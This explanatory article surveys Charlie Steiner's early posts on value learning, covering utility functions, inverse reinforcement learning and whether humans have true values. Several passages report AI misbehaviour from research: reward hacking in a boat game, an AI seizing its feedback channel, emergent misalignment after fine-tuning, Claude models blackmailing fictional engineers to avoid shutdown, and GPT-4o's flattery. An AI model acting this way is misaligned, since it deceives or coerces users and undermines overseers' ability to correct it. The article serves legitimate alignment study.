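# Charlie Steiner's early posts on value learning, 2018–2020

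## Value learning and the assumption that people have a utility function

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment that tries to get an AI to infer what people value, so that it can act on those values. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want from them. Between 2018 and 2020 Charlie Steiner, an independent researcher with a PhD in physics, wrote several posts about value learning on LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical work. The best known is *Humans aren't agents - what then for value learning?* (2019). In it, Steiner argues that no single description of a person's wants is the true one, so programmers cannot simply tell an AI to find one.

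Much of the earlier work had assumed that such a description exists, usually in the form of a utility function. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. There were good reasons for this assumption, but it had run into a formal difficulty before Steiner's first post in the series.

### Why infer values at all?

Programmers often tell a learning system what to aim for by writing a reward function, which scores the system's actions. Simple scoring rules can go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a system trained to score points never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. This is harmless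 in a game, but the same paper also discusses future systems that plan cities or help run companies, and what people want from a city is much harder to write down than what they want from a boat race.

In value learning, a machine works out what to aim for from evidence about people. LessWrong's *Value Learning* page traces this idea to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, "Learning What to Value". Dewey's agent starts with a large pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each. It revises those probabilities as it interacts with the world, and it chooses actions by their expected value across the pool. Nobody has to write down the right function, but it has to be in the pool and the evidence has to favour it.

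Steiner makes a plain case for value learning in *Value learning for moral essentialists* (2019). If people know something about morality, an AI can learn it from them, just as a student can learn that lithium is the third element without checking in a laboratory. One worry is that the AI would also learn the moral errors of its time. Steiner agrees that a list of current rules would go out of date, but says an AI could instead learn the intuitions and dispositions that lead people to their moral judgments. Such an AI might become an abolitionist if it were sent back to the 1700s. Steiner asks only for more confidence in the AI than in the status quo, not for certainty that it will do right.

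### Utility functions, IRL and CIRL

The usual justification for describing wants with numbers is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose someone can compare any two gambles, never prefers in a circle (A to B, B to C, and C to A), and meets two other consistency conditions. Then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as that person does. The numbers matter only for how they rank gambles, so scoring cake at 1 and an apple at 0 describes the same preference as scoring them at 30 and 10.

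Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. The simplest versions assume that the person behaves optimally. A popular refinement allows for random mistakes by assuming that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Someone who values cake at 1 and an apple at 0 would then choose the cake about 73 per cent of the time, and the learner would treat the occasional apple as noise.

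Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a game in which a person knows the reward and an AI, which does not, tries to help by learning it from that person. If the person likes cake, the AI tries to get cake for the person, whereas an AI that adopted the person's liking would try to get cake for itself. The person can also choose actions that teach the AI. According to Steiner's *How to get value learning and reference wrong* (2019), an AI in IRL tries to copy whatever generated its data, while an AI in CIRL pursues the true reward, which it assumes is known to the person who generated the data. CIRL still needs a model of the person. As Steiner's *The artificial intentional stance* (2019) points out, it assumes that an agent is producing the examples, and the programmer fixes the model of that agent in advance.

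### The case for treating people as agents with errors

In these discussions, an agent is something whose behaviour we can explain by beliefs plus one definite set of wants. The field's working assumption is that people are agents who make mistakes, and there are good reasons for it.

The assumption that people have a utility function is precise enough to program and test. Owain Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann review, built particular biases into their models of people, such as short-sighted planning and discounting the future too steeply at first. Their method inferred the biases and the preferences together. If the model of the bias is wrong, its predictions can reveal the error.

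The assumption also predicts a lot for very little effort. A commenter on *Humans aren't agents* gave the example of Garry Kasparov playing chess against a random opponent. If you treat Kasparov as someone who wants to win and is good at it, you can predict the result without being able to predict the moves. To get the same forecast by modelling the parts of Kasparov's mind, you would need to be about as good at chess as Kasparov. (Past results would do the job too, as the commenter conceded, but then the forecast would not come from the model of the mind.)

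The most important reason is that an AI that knows what a person was trying to achieve can find a better way to achieve it, while an AI that imitates the person can at best match them, mistakes included. Surpassing people in this way is the aim of "ambitious" value learning, which the researcher Rohin Shah described in *Value Learning* (2018–2019), a sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Shah, 2018) defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for the AI to maximise. The function should capture what humans care about, so that an AI better at pursuing it can make the world better for people than they could have made it themselves.

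To see whether the problem can be solved even in principle, Shah makes it as easy as possible. The AI has unlimited computing power and data, and it can put a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what happens. One commenter objected that someone with a different past is a different person with different values, so these experiments would never yield one consistent utility function. Someone replied that the AI could start from the person as they are today and leave their real memories in place, but granted that if values do shift with every new experience, any scheme in which an AI maximises a utility function is in trouble.

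In the same discussion, participants considered the complaint that people have no true utility function because they contradict themselves. The defence was that one could, in theory, rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and call any function that makes it optimal the utility function we want. This requires only an ordering of the sequences, not that people be consistent. Another participant objected that the defence now depends entirely on "best", which nobody had said how to measure. I think this objection is right as far as it goes, because the defence shows that a target could exist but not how anyone could find it from behaviour.

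Shah did not expect the ambitious version to work, and said the sequence would argue against aiming for it. To do better than a person, an AI has to identify which of that person's actions were mistakes. Random slips average out over many observations, but biases don't. Suppose someone would rather eat apples but gives in to cake every evening. A learner that allows only for random noise will assign a higher probability each evening to this person loving cake.

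### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Mindermann asked what happens if the AI does not know in advance what kind of mistakes people make. They modelled a person as two parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Together they produce the policy, π, which describes what the person does in each situation, so p(R) = π. The AI sees only π and has to recover R.

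Suppose a person picks cake over an apple. Here are three explanations:

- The person is a maximiser who values cake at 1 and the apple at 0.
- The person is a minimiser, who always goes for the lower score, and values cake at 0 and the apple at 1.
- The person is a creature that always picks cake and values nothing.

All three accounts predict that the person will choose cake, but they differ on what a helpful AI should do. On the first account it should serve cake, on the second it should serve apples, and on the third it makes no difference. Watching the person choose again will not show which account is right, since all three predict cake again. Asking will not help either, because an answer is one more piece of behaviour, and a minimiser who says "I love cake" is as consistent with the evidence as a maximiser who says it.

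Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general version, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. To prove this, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy. They assume the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they also show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the maximum possible. Regret here is the gap between the best achievable value and the value a policy achieves.

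Results of this kind are common in machine learning, and the usual response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and by that measure the razor fails, even though the minimiser who secretly hates cake feels contrived.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the person's behaviour, since applying p to R gives π. This sets a minimum length for the explanation. A description of the behaviour itself, plus a few symbols meaning "this person does this and wants nothing", fits perfectly and is almost as short as possible. The same is true of the explanation that gives a score of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. That explanation sounds like common sense for a single slice of cake, but applied to a whole life,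 it implies that every forgotten key and every lost chess game was exactly what the person wanted.

The explanation we would accept is probably longer. For the reluctant cake-eater, it has to include the wish to eat apples, the weakness for cake, and how strong that weakness is in each situation. The paper's own example is anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers sway people's judgments. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person needs figures like these for every bias. It also depends on judgments about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures and individuals, and even with the order in which a researcher asks the questions.

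This last step is argued rather than proved, and the paper labels it a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the correct explanation the shortest. The paper therefore restricts its claims to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as changing a sign take little code. But one of its results does not need the conjecture. Reversing both parts of the correct explanation, so that someone who pursues R becomes someone who avoids the opposite of R, leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

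People constantly guess what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that these assumptions go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, plus enough data, would let an AI infer the rest. In one example, proposed in the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, the AI would first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn the values from those lives. A commenter pointed out that this treats everything people do as possibly mistaken except what they say about how they want to live, and the proposer admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about how to live as well.

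That adds a requirement to the original picture without refuting it, because an AI with the right assumptions can still recover the wants behind people's behaviour. Steiner came to doubt that there was one right set of wants to recover.

### Steiner and the posts

Steiner has a PhD in condensed matter physics, used to post on LessWrong as "Manfred", and writes about value learning independently. The Future of Life Institute's *Charlie Steiner* page also gives "Independent" as the affiliation, and lists among Steiner's interests the problem of translating values between the different models of the world that different systems learn. Steiner did not start out as a critic of utility functions. *The AI is the model* (2019) recalls an early hope of extracting something like a utility function, purely about preferences, which one could plug into an AI that would do the planning separately. The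 main posts from these years, with dates from the posts and from LessWrong's indexes, including LessWrong's *Human Values*, are:

- 20 July 2018: *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?*
- 26 February 2019: *How to get value learning and reference wrong*
- 15 March 2019: *Humans aren't agents - what then for value learning?*
- 6 May 2019: *Value learning for moral essentialists*
- 10 May 2019: *Training human models is an unsolved problem*
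- Summer 2019: *The artificial intentional stance*
- 3 October 2019: *Can we make peace with moral indeterminacy?*
- 4 October 2019: *The AI is the model*
- 8 October 2019: *What's the dream for giving natural language commands to AI?*
- 10 February 2020: *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*
- 25 July 2020: *Constraints from naturalized ethics*
- 10 November 2020: *Modeling humans: what's the point?*

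## Can a few examples or a few words teach an AI what is good?

An AI that cannot infer what people want from their behaviour might still learn it from examples that people have labelled good or bad. Steiner explored this in an early post, *Communicating concepts in value learning*. The usual proposals fitted a template for human values, such as a utility function with adjustable parameters, to a huge set of labelled cases. Steiner thought this took too much data, and feared the AI would learn "stuff that humans can be convinced is good" instead of what is good.

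People can learn a category from very few examples. A friend who sees two burritos can pick out a third because they already know a lot about food and only have to work out which kind you mean. Steiner wanted an AI to learn the same way, using unlabelled experience to fill the gaps between a few labelled cases. In a toy version, the AI sorts everything it has observed into clusters and uses the examples to identify the good one. The AI would also keep the examples so that it could reapply them whenever its understanding of the world improved.

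A commenter asked what would happen if an AI with superhuman engineering skill learned "burrito" from millions of good burritos, millions of bad ones and plenty of things that aren't burritos, and was then told to make something more like the good ones. It could build a burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside. None of the examples contains such a robot, and the burrito otherwise matches the good ones, so it is closer to them than to the bad ones. The examples all come from the small range of things that people and nature have made, and the AI can build things far outside that range.

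Steiner replied that the clusters would be among the features the AI had learned rather than among raw measurements, and that a good learner might have a feature for whether food harms the eater. Steiner's answer to whether an AI would form that feature after seeing only a million scans of burritos was "Well, maybe." Steiner added that an AI that had also observed what happens when people eat burritos would deserve more trust. Even then, the AI would have to treat harmlessness as part of what the examples meant, which turned out to be the harder problem.

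### The model-utility learner

In 2018 Steiner set out a more definite design in *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* It came from the alignment researcher Abram Demski, who had discussed teaching an AI to build good bridges by showing it a few. This model-utility learner has three parts:

1. One algorithm observes the world without labels and learns a model that predicts what will happen next.
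2. A second algorithm takes a few labelled examples of good behaviour and learns which sequences of states in that model are good.
3. The AI follows whatever strategies lead to states that the second algorithm rates as strongly good.

Steiner was fond of this design but expected it to fail "immediately, deeply". Many different concepts fit the examples about equally well, and the one people have in mind is a very small target. Image classifiers already have this problem. They can learn the texture of a dog's fur without its outline, or treat the grass in the background as part of being a dog. An AI learning human values might rely on similarly incidental features, or group the examples by features that nobody had thought of. Steiner granted that a rich model of the world would help, as more data would, but didn't think it would guarantee success.

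A cleverer learner has a different problem, because the best explanation of the training examples is that people chose them. People can choose a case that is persuasive but not good, or a series of flashing lights can make them press the "good" button. An AI that predicted the examples perfectly would include those cases too. It would have learned what people put in a training set rather than what is good.

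### Pointing at the people who point

Steiner called the missing skill "reference", the ability to get from an act of pointing to the thing pointed at. Philosophers have written a great deal about reference, so Steiner searched their work for an explanation, precise enough to program, of how a listener works out what a speaker means. Much of that work instead deals with why a sentence about one Vanya Ivanova refers to her and not to a namesake.

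Steiner then tried to supply the account, and in February 2019 published a retrospective on why the attempt had failed. The plan was to work out reference separately and then add it to the model-utility learner. According to Steiner, an unpublished draft treated reference as a game in which the AI sees some objects and scores well if it finds the boundary a person would obviously draw around them.

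To play well, the AI needs the right starting biases. You could use gestures and broken Latin to get an ancient Roman to pick out horses. A horse is very complicated, but the Roman already has the concept and a short word for it. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, is physically much simpler, yet the Roman would need many lessons to recognise it. Steiner wanted the AI to have short internal codes for concepts that are obvious to people and long codes for concepts alien to them, so that it would try the obvious ones first.

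Enough examples can outweigh a bias like this towards the right concept. Suppose the bias favours "strawberry" over "whatever people would offer as a strawberry" by 20 bits, or about a million to one. If the second concept predicts each example even a tenth of a bit better, the two are equally likely after 200 examples, and the wrong one is more likely after that. Steiner concluded that the AI was training at the wrong game, since even the best possible play would not produce good behaviour.

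Steiner next tried a repair based on the cooperative game in CIRL. The AI would treat the examples as moves by another player who is trying to point at something. If the player offers real strawberries and never a plastic one, that suggests plastic ones don't count, even though a realistic fake could fool people. The AI would learn from what the player was trying to do, so a mistaken label would no longer define the concept.

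The AI might decide that the other player is the people giving the examples, or that it is the whole process that produces the examples, including everything that fools those people. In the second case, the AI would again learn what people would call a strawberry. To rule this out, the programmers have to point the AI at the people, but identifying the intended thing in its model of the world is the skill they were trying to teach it. They could avoid this circularity by specifying by hand what counts as a person and how that person chooses examples. CIRL does something like this, but examples were supposed to spare the programmers that kind of work.

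Steiner's last draft therefore started by modeling people on their own terms, but it ran into trouble with vague concepts. People have no exact definition of a heap, and what they call one depends on context, but this doesn't bother them. Their judgments of what is good also shift with context, yet they tend to think goodness has an essence that someone could extract. Even if an AI copied a person's mental map and found "goodness" on it, the AI would still have to translate that concept into its own terms to make plans. The models of people Steiner imagined were also so fine-grained that no single part of them was "the values".

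### Giving the AI its goals in English

Language seems a better way to show an AI what is good than a handful of examples, because words already divide the world roughly as people do. In October 2019 Steiner worked through a scheme for using language this way. A crude version is easy to build. A camera connected to image-captioning software, with the goal set to "cat", will look for cats, but getting it to look for what is best in life is much harder.

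Steiner's scheme trains a system to compress and reconstruct both sensory data and text, using the same internal representation for both. The system also practises translating between the two on a smaller set of matched pairs. Each word is meant to push the system to form a matching concept, so that it represents a dog as a dog and not as a patch of fur. Programmers then write a description such as "human values satisfied", and the system chooses actions that make its model of the world fit the description.

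The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, predicted that machine learning would supply the common sense anyway. It described the hard part as getting an AI that understands people to act on their instructions as they meant them. The scheme also had no defence against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone pushes it hard as a target. An AI trying to receive the message "you did what we wanted" can do so most reliably by taking control of whatever sends the message.

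Steiner agreed that this was serious and traced it to the matched pairs, because the most accurate way to predict their text is to model the keyboard it came from. The unlabelled training counteracts this by teaching the system how language normally describes the world. If an AI hacked its text channel, a sentence about nanomachines guarding a text channel would describe the result much better than one about satisfied human values. This is a reasonable defence for a system with limited resources, but Steiner conceded that with unlimited computing power the unlabelled training would also lead the system to model the keyboard.

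### Would better machine learning be enough?

Responding to Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, which proposed building a utility function out of many small preferences, Steiner raised a more general worry about systems trained to predict. Steiner argued that human values show up only at a middle level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI scored only on prediction will come under pressure to describe the world at a lower level, where it can be more accurate. Its categories will then extend to new cases differently from ours.

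With today's medicine, an AI that aims to keep someone healthy and an AI that aims to keep each of their organs in its present condition would recommend much the same things. If technology could replace the organs, a person who wanted to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, but the second AI would try to prevent it.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI that understands the level below our values may be able to express our values in terms of that level, which would help. People's brains also encode concepts differently from one another, yet a visitor to a foreign country can learn what the locals value. The commenter argued that nobody will build a general AI without solving generalisation, the 
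central machine learning problem of extending what has been learned to new cases, so good methods will exist by the time anyone needs them for values. The commenter added that an image classifier already learns people's preferences about how to sort images, and that so far researchers had not needed special methods for other kinds of preferences.

The AI also doesn't have to generalise perfectly. It can list every reasonable way of extending what it has learned, construct cases where these give different answers, and ask people about those cases until it is confident of what they want. For example, it would ask about robots in burritos before making a burrito with a robot in it. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning.

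Steiner answered that training data alone never determine how to generalize beyond them. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, helps with images because the boundaries between kinds of image are usually smooth, and people know this. Someone has to supply the corresponding knowledge about values, which is hard. Asking people also has limits, because they contradict themselves about remote situations and protect their self-image, and the AI would bring them the hardest questions and treat their answers as strong evidence.

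The two of them were partly talking about different things, and Steiner separated three senses of "generalize well":

- **Same kind of case:** the AI predicts people's answers to new moral questions like those it trained on. Most machine learning works on this.
- **New kind of case:** the AI predicts their answers in situations that the training never covered, like a system that learns to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary and then gets 33 right.
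- **Better than the examples:** the AI gives better answers than its flawed teachers, like one that learns Atari games from human players and then outplays them.

The commenter was concerned with the second and thought active learning could lead from there to the third. Active learning could help when people would recognise a better answer on seeing it, but it cannot expose an error that everyone the AI asks would repeat. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that the AI couldn't identify such an error from behaviour alone either. The commenter replied, fairly, that if no human judgment is good enough to rely on, people can't rely on their own judgment to build the AI. Steiner thought the AI should model people, including their mistakes, rather than look for a setting in which it could simply trust them.

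### What a little fine-tuning does to a language model

Large language models now provide a test of both views. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust their behaviour with a much smaller second round of training, called fine-tuning. Steiner had imagined roughly this order, with unlabelled data first and a few examples afterwards.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also behaved badly in settings unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the finding to other subjects, to models without safety training and to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that small models trained on three new datasets gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the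 time and stayed coherent 99 per cent of the time, compared with 6 and 69 per cent before. One reader objected that these models had less far to generalise than models trained on code, because the new datasets and the test questions both involve people asking for advice in English.

A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects, but *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* reports that this required a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on those subjects. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that general misalignment fitted the training data better than narrow misalignment and held up better when they disturbed the model. Experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment, which supports Steiner's point that how a model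 will generalise is not obvious from its training data.

The general concept seems to exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) locates it in models that have had no harmful training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for its origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination. When they strengthened single features of this kind in well-behaved models, up to 62 per cent of answers became misaligned.

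This is very close to what *Communicating concepts* hoped for, except that the concept is a bad one. The model learned about villains from unlabelled text, and a narrow set of examples was enough to pick out that concept. The result also counts against the prediction argument, at least for now, since training for prediction gave these models concepts of human character and not just of chemistry. Steiner could reply that people wrote the text, so it already describes the world at their level, and that the argument was about systems with far greater resources. Both points are fair, but they are compatible with a wide range of useful systems that think in roughly human terms.

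Commenting on emergent misalignment, Steiner thought it more likely that bad behaviour was a coherent direction inside the model than that being a trustworthy assistant was, and that it took a certain amount of fine-tuning to make the bad behaviour stick. Steiner also doubted that models slide into misalignment after a small push. If good behaviour were that fragile, a push should send the model back to plain text prediction, not to "evil" answers.

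*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* defends the explanation Steiner found unlikely, that the model loses its inhibitions and moves back towards text prediction. Some evidence supports this. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features tied to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. But it also strengthened features for deception and manipulation, and strengthening one feature was enough to misalign a model that had kept its safety training. On this evidence, Steiner's guess looks more likely.

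### Teaching a model good principles

Good behaviour can spread too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations only reduced this to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

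The researchers then tried examples that looked much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants the model to have. Training on these examples worked as well as the best of the earlier training, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. These results support the commenter's view, since fairly ordinary training methods taught values that carried over to situations the examples did not cover.

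In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues found that such gains can be brittle. Their models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. They first trained a model on documents about a charter of fair rules, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew always led to the same decision. The examples therefore fit two concepts equally well, which was Steiner's complaint in 2018. When tested on cases where the two led to different decisions, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, so the documents had resolved the ambiguity. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed to favour the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about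 its values would not have revealed the change.

The researchers also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the examples. The largest model followed those clauses 53 per cent of the time if it had read about the charter and 19 per cent if it had not. For a smaller model the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. Written principles helped, but much less reliably than examples, which taught the other five clauses fully even to models that had never read the charter. The setting is artificial and they ran most conditions only once, so the exact figures matter less than how few examples it took to reverse the result.

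In both studies the experimenters knew which answers they wanted, so the results are evidence about Steiner's second sense of generalisation but tell us little about the third. OpenAI's GPT-4o shows what can happen when an AI is judged by people's approval. According to the forum post *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, the company trained it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it became so flattering that OpenAI had to withdraw an update. Steiner described the general problem in a comment on LessWrong. Scientists can discover their mistakes by testing their ideas against nature, but an AI has no comparable check on its ethics, so it can mistake people's systematic flaws for things they value and win their approval by doing so.

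## The argument that humans are not agents, and its critics

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that we cannot infer what people really want, beneath their mistakes, from behaviour alone. In *Humans aren't agents*, Steiner went further and argued that people have no such underlying wants, so even someone who knew every physical fact about a person could not find them.

### From a thermostat to heroin

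Steiner's first example is a simple thermostat. It has one temperature sensor, a dial, and a switch that turns on the furnace whenever the sensor reads lower than the dial. You can predict what it will do by supposing it wants the house to be at the temperature on the dial. But if you block the vents that carry warm air upstairs, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them. It now behaves as if it only wanted the downstairs to be warm.

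The table compares three models of a thermostat set to 20°C. The temperatures and the lamp in the last row are hypothetical. The lamp keeps the sensor 10 degrees warmer than the air around it.

| Environment | Downstairs | Upstairs | Sensor | "It wants the whole house at 20°C" | "It wants the downstairs at 20°C" | "It turns on the furnace when the sensor's voltage is below the dial's" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
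| Vents open | 20°C | 20°C | 20°C | Right | Right | Right |
| Upstairs vents blocked | 20°C | 14°C | 20°C | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Vents open, lamp by the sensor | 10°C | 10°C | 20°C | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Only the last model is always right, and it doesn't include the house. You could still phrase it as a desire to send a signal when one voltage is lower than another, but "desire" would add nothing to the physics.

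Steiner's argument runs as follows:

1. To say that something wants X is to use a model that predicts its behaviour in some range of environments.
2. Outside that range the model fails, as the whole-house model does when someone blocks the vents.
3. You can repair the model so that it covers more environments, but each repair makes it more mechanical, until "wanting" drops out.
4. People are like this too. In the environment of our ancestors, Steiner would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. Add Doritos, and Steiner eats those instead, so the model becomes "wants things that taste good". Pump heroin into Steiner's brain, and Steiner will act like someone who wants more heroin, which anatomy and chemistry predict better than taste does.
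5. None of these levels of description is the one where a person's true values live.
6. Telling a computer to assume that people are agents and infer their values therefore does not tell it what to find.

Most of the disagreement is about step 5. Steiner argues that the fruit model failed for the same reason as the whole-house model: the environment had moved outside its range. A critic could object that the Doritos show he wanted tasty food all along and never cared about fruit. But blocking a vent doesn't show that controlling the upstairs temperature was never part of the thermostat's goal. And if Doritos did reveal a deeper want than fruit, heroin would presumably reveal a deeper one still, which few people would want an AI to act on.

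*Value learning for moral essentialists* suggests that people expect something deeper because they tend to assume that every category has an essence. They once explained heat by a heat substance and opium's effects by a "sleepiness essence", and they think of goodness in the same way.

In the comments, Steiner said that people do want things in the everyday sense, meaning that models that include wants are useful for predicting people. Steiner denied only that a person's physical state picks out one privileged set of wants. Steiner still thought some descriptions were better than others, and was confident that a simple description in terms of chemistry would be a bad one if we are trying to extend the way we ordinarily talk about our values.

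### Where the train lines split

If no single description of humans is the true one, an AI that learns about human values is learning a way to describe people, in terms of beliefs and desires, that it can use to plan. Steiner concluded that the AI may have to learn from people how they model people.

Steiner also warned that such stories could fail once an AI started searching a vast range of possible environments for the best one. The post cites an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), for the reasons. Alexander starts from the fact that two measures can usually go together without being highest in the same person. For example, people with strong arms tend to have strong grips, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip.

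Happiness works the same way. Scandinavians give their lives the highest ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, Latin Americans report the most positive emotion, and Africans rate their lives as the most meaningful. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, and children learn the word from easy cases like these. But the easy cases don't settle whether life ratings, positive emotion or meaning is what counts, so two people can agree on almost every question about happiness but disagree about whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

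Moral systems also agree on the easy cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would have everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, then split, with one going to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. A passenger who stays on the shared stretch never has to choose a line. Alexander intuitively tries to follow all the lines at once, so every destination past the split seems wrong.

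One reader, Robert L, objected that the strongest arm and the strongest grip at least belong to similar people, while the moral systems end up in opposite places. Alexander had already conceded this in the essay, which is why he brought in the trains. Others suggested principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding what several measures have in common. Another commenter, jorgenharris, replied that this would help if the measures were all imperfect signs of one underlying thing called happiness, but could not show whether emotion or satisfaction matters more. Steiner has the same doubt about values, since better statistics can't find one underlying thing if none exists.

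Another reader drew the practical lesson that we should stay in the region where moral systems mostly agree. That is good advice for people, who lack the power to remake the world, but the commenter Simon_Jester pointed out that it becomes a problem for a being that has that power.

### The artificial intentional stance

Steiner returned to the AI's side of the problem a few months later in *The artificial intentional stance*. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting things, which jbkjr (2021) sets out in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. With the physical stance, you use the laws of physics, which could in principle predict anything. With the design stance, you ignore the physical details and assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do, as when you use a computer without thinking about its circuits. With the intentional stance, you treat the thing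 as having beliefs and desires. Steiner wanted an AI that could take the intentional stance towards people the way people do.

Suppose you want an AI to learn that you want to eat a strawberry. You might let it build whatever model of the world predicts best, which Steiner calls its native ontology, and then add a rule that you are a special object with desires. Steiner expected this to fail because "eat" and "strawberry" are human concepts too. When a friend thinks about your wanting a strawberry, they think of the strawberry as something you could pick, buy or eat, not as a collection of molecules. An AI that represented eating as sugar and water entering the gut might see nothing wrong with a feeding tube.

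Steiner related this to the psychologist James J. Gibson's idea of affordances, the possibilities for action that someone sees in their surroundings. Most people see a door as something to open or lock, while an experienced thief may see ways around it. The AI therefore needs a model of the whole world in terms of the actions people see as possible in it. Its planning also has to be able to use that model, because an accurate account of what people want is no help if it has no effect on what the AI does.

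CIRL needs such a model too, because the AI's examples really come from the entire universe, including the person, the keyboard and everything that influenced them, rather than from a lone agent. An AI that can model only part of this might pick a part that doesn't correspond to a person. To cooperate with people, it has to model the examples as coming from human-sized agents who could be its teammates.

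Training this model is difficult. Scoring it on prediction would push it back towards the native ontology, for the reasons in the previous section. Steiner also considered rewarding it for predicting well with limited resources, since people may use the intentional stance because it is efficient. But people's psychological theories have changed over history, so there is clearly more than one efficient way to model people, and an AI could settle on an inhuman one. It therefore needs information from people about how they understand people. The model also has to capture enough detail to be accurate, but not so much that beliefs and desires disappear, as they did for the thermostat.

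This is a list of requirements more than a design. Steiner left open whether you should trust an AI with such a model of you to design an entirely new environment it expected you to enjoy. Steiner planned to look next at whether prompting GPT-2, a language model of the time, with "Q: What does the human want? A:" could solve AI safety.

### Objections from the comments

One commenter on *Humans aren't agents* argued that anyone building an AI wants something from it, and is therefore an agent with respect to that thing. The commenter also proposed testing a model of people by whether it predicts that people would invent it. People who merely reacted to stimuli would never write a book about control theory, the mathematics of devices like thermostats, and a model of people as complicated thermostats would not predict that one of them would write a post about it.

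Steiner replied that a model of every particle in a person's body would predict the post without mentioning wants. The commenter agreed, given enough computing power, but said that no human could use physics to predict that people will invent physics. Steiner then suggested an intermediate model, with psychological parts that together fill the role wants usually fill and sometimes conflict with each other. It could predict everything people say about wanting without any part that represents a want. The commenter answered with the example of Kasparov's chess game.

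The Kasparov example shows that treating people as agents saves effort, which Steiner had already accepted, but not how to decide which wants to attribute to them. "Kasparov wants to win" and "Kasparov wants people to admire the win" both predict that he will beat a random opponent, but an AI that wanted to help Kasparov would need to know which was right.

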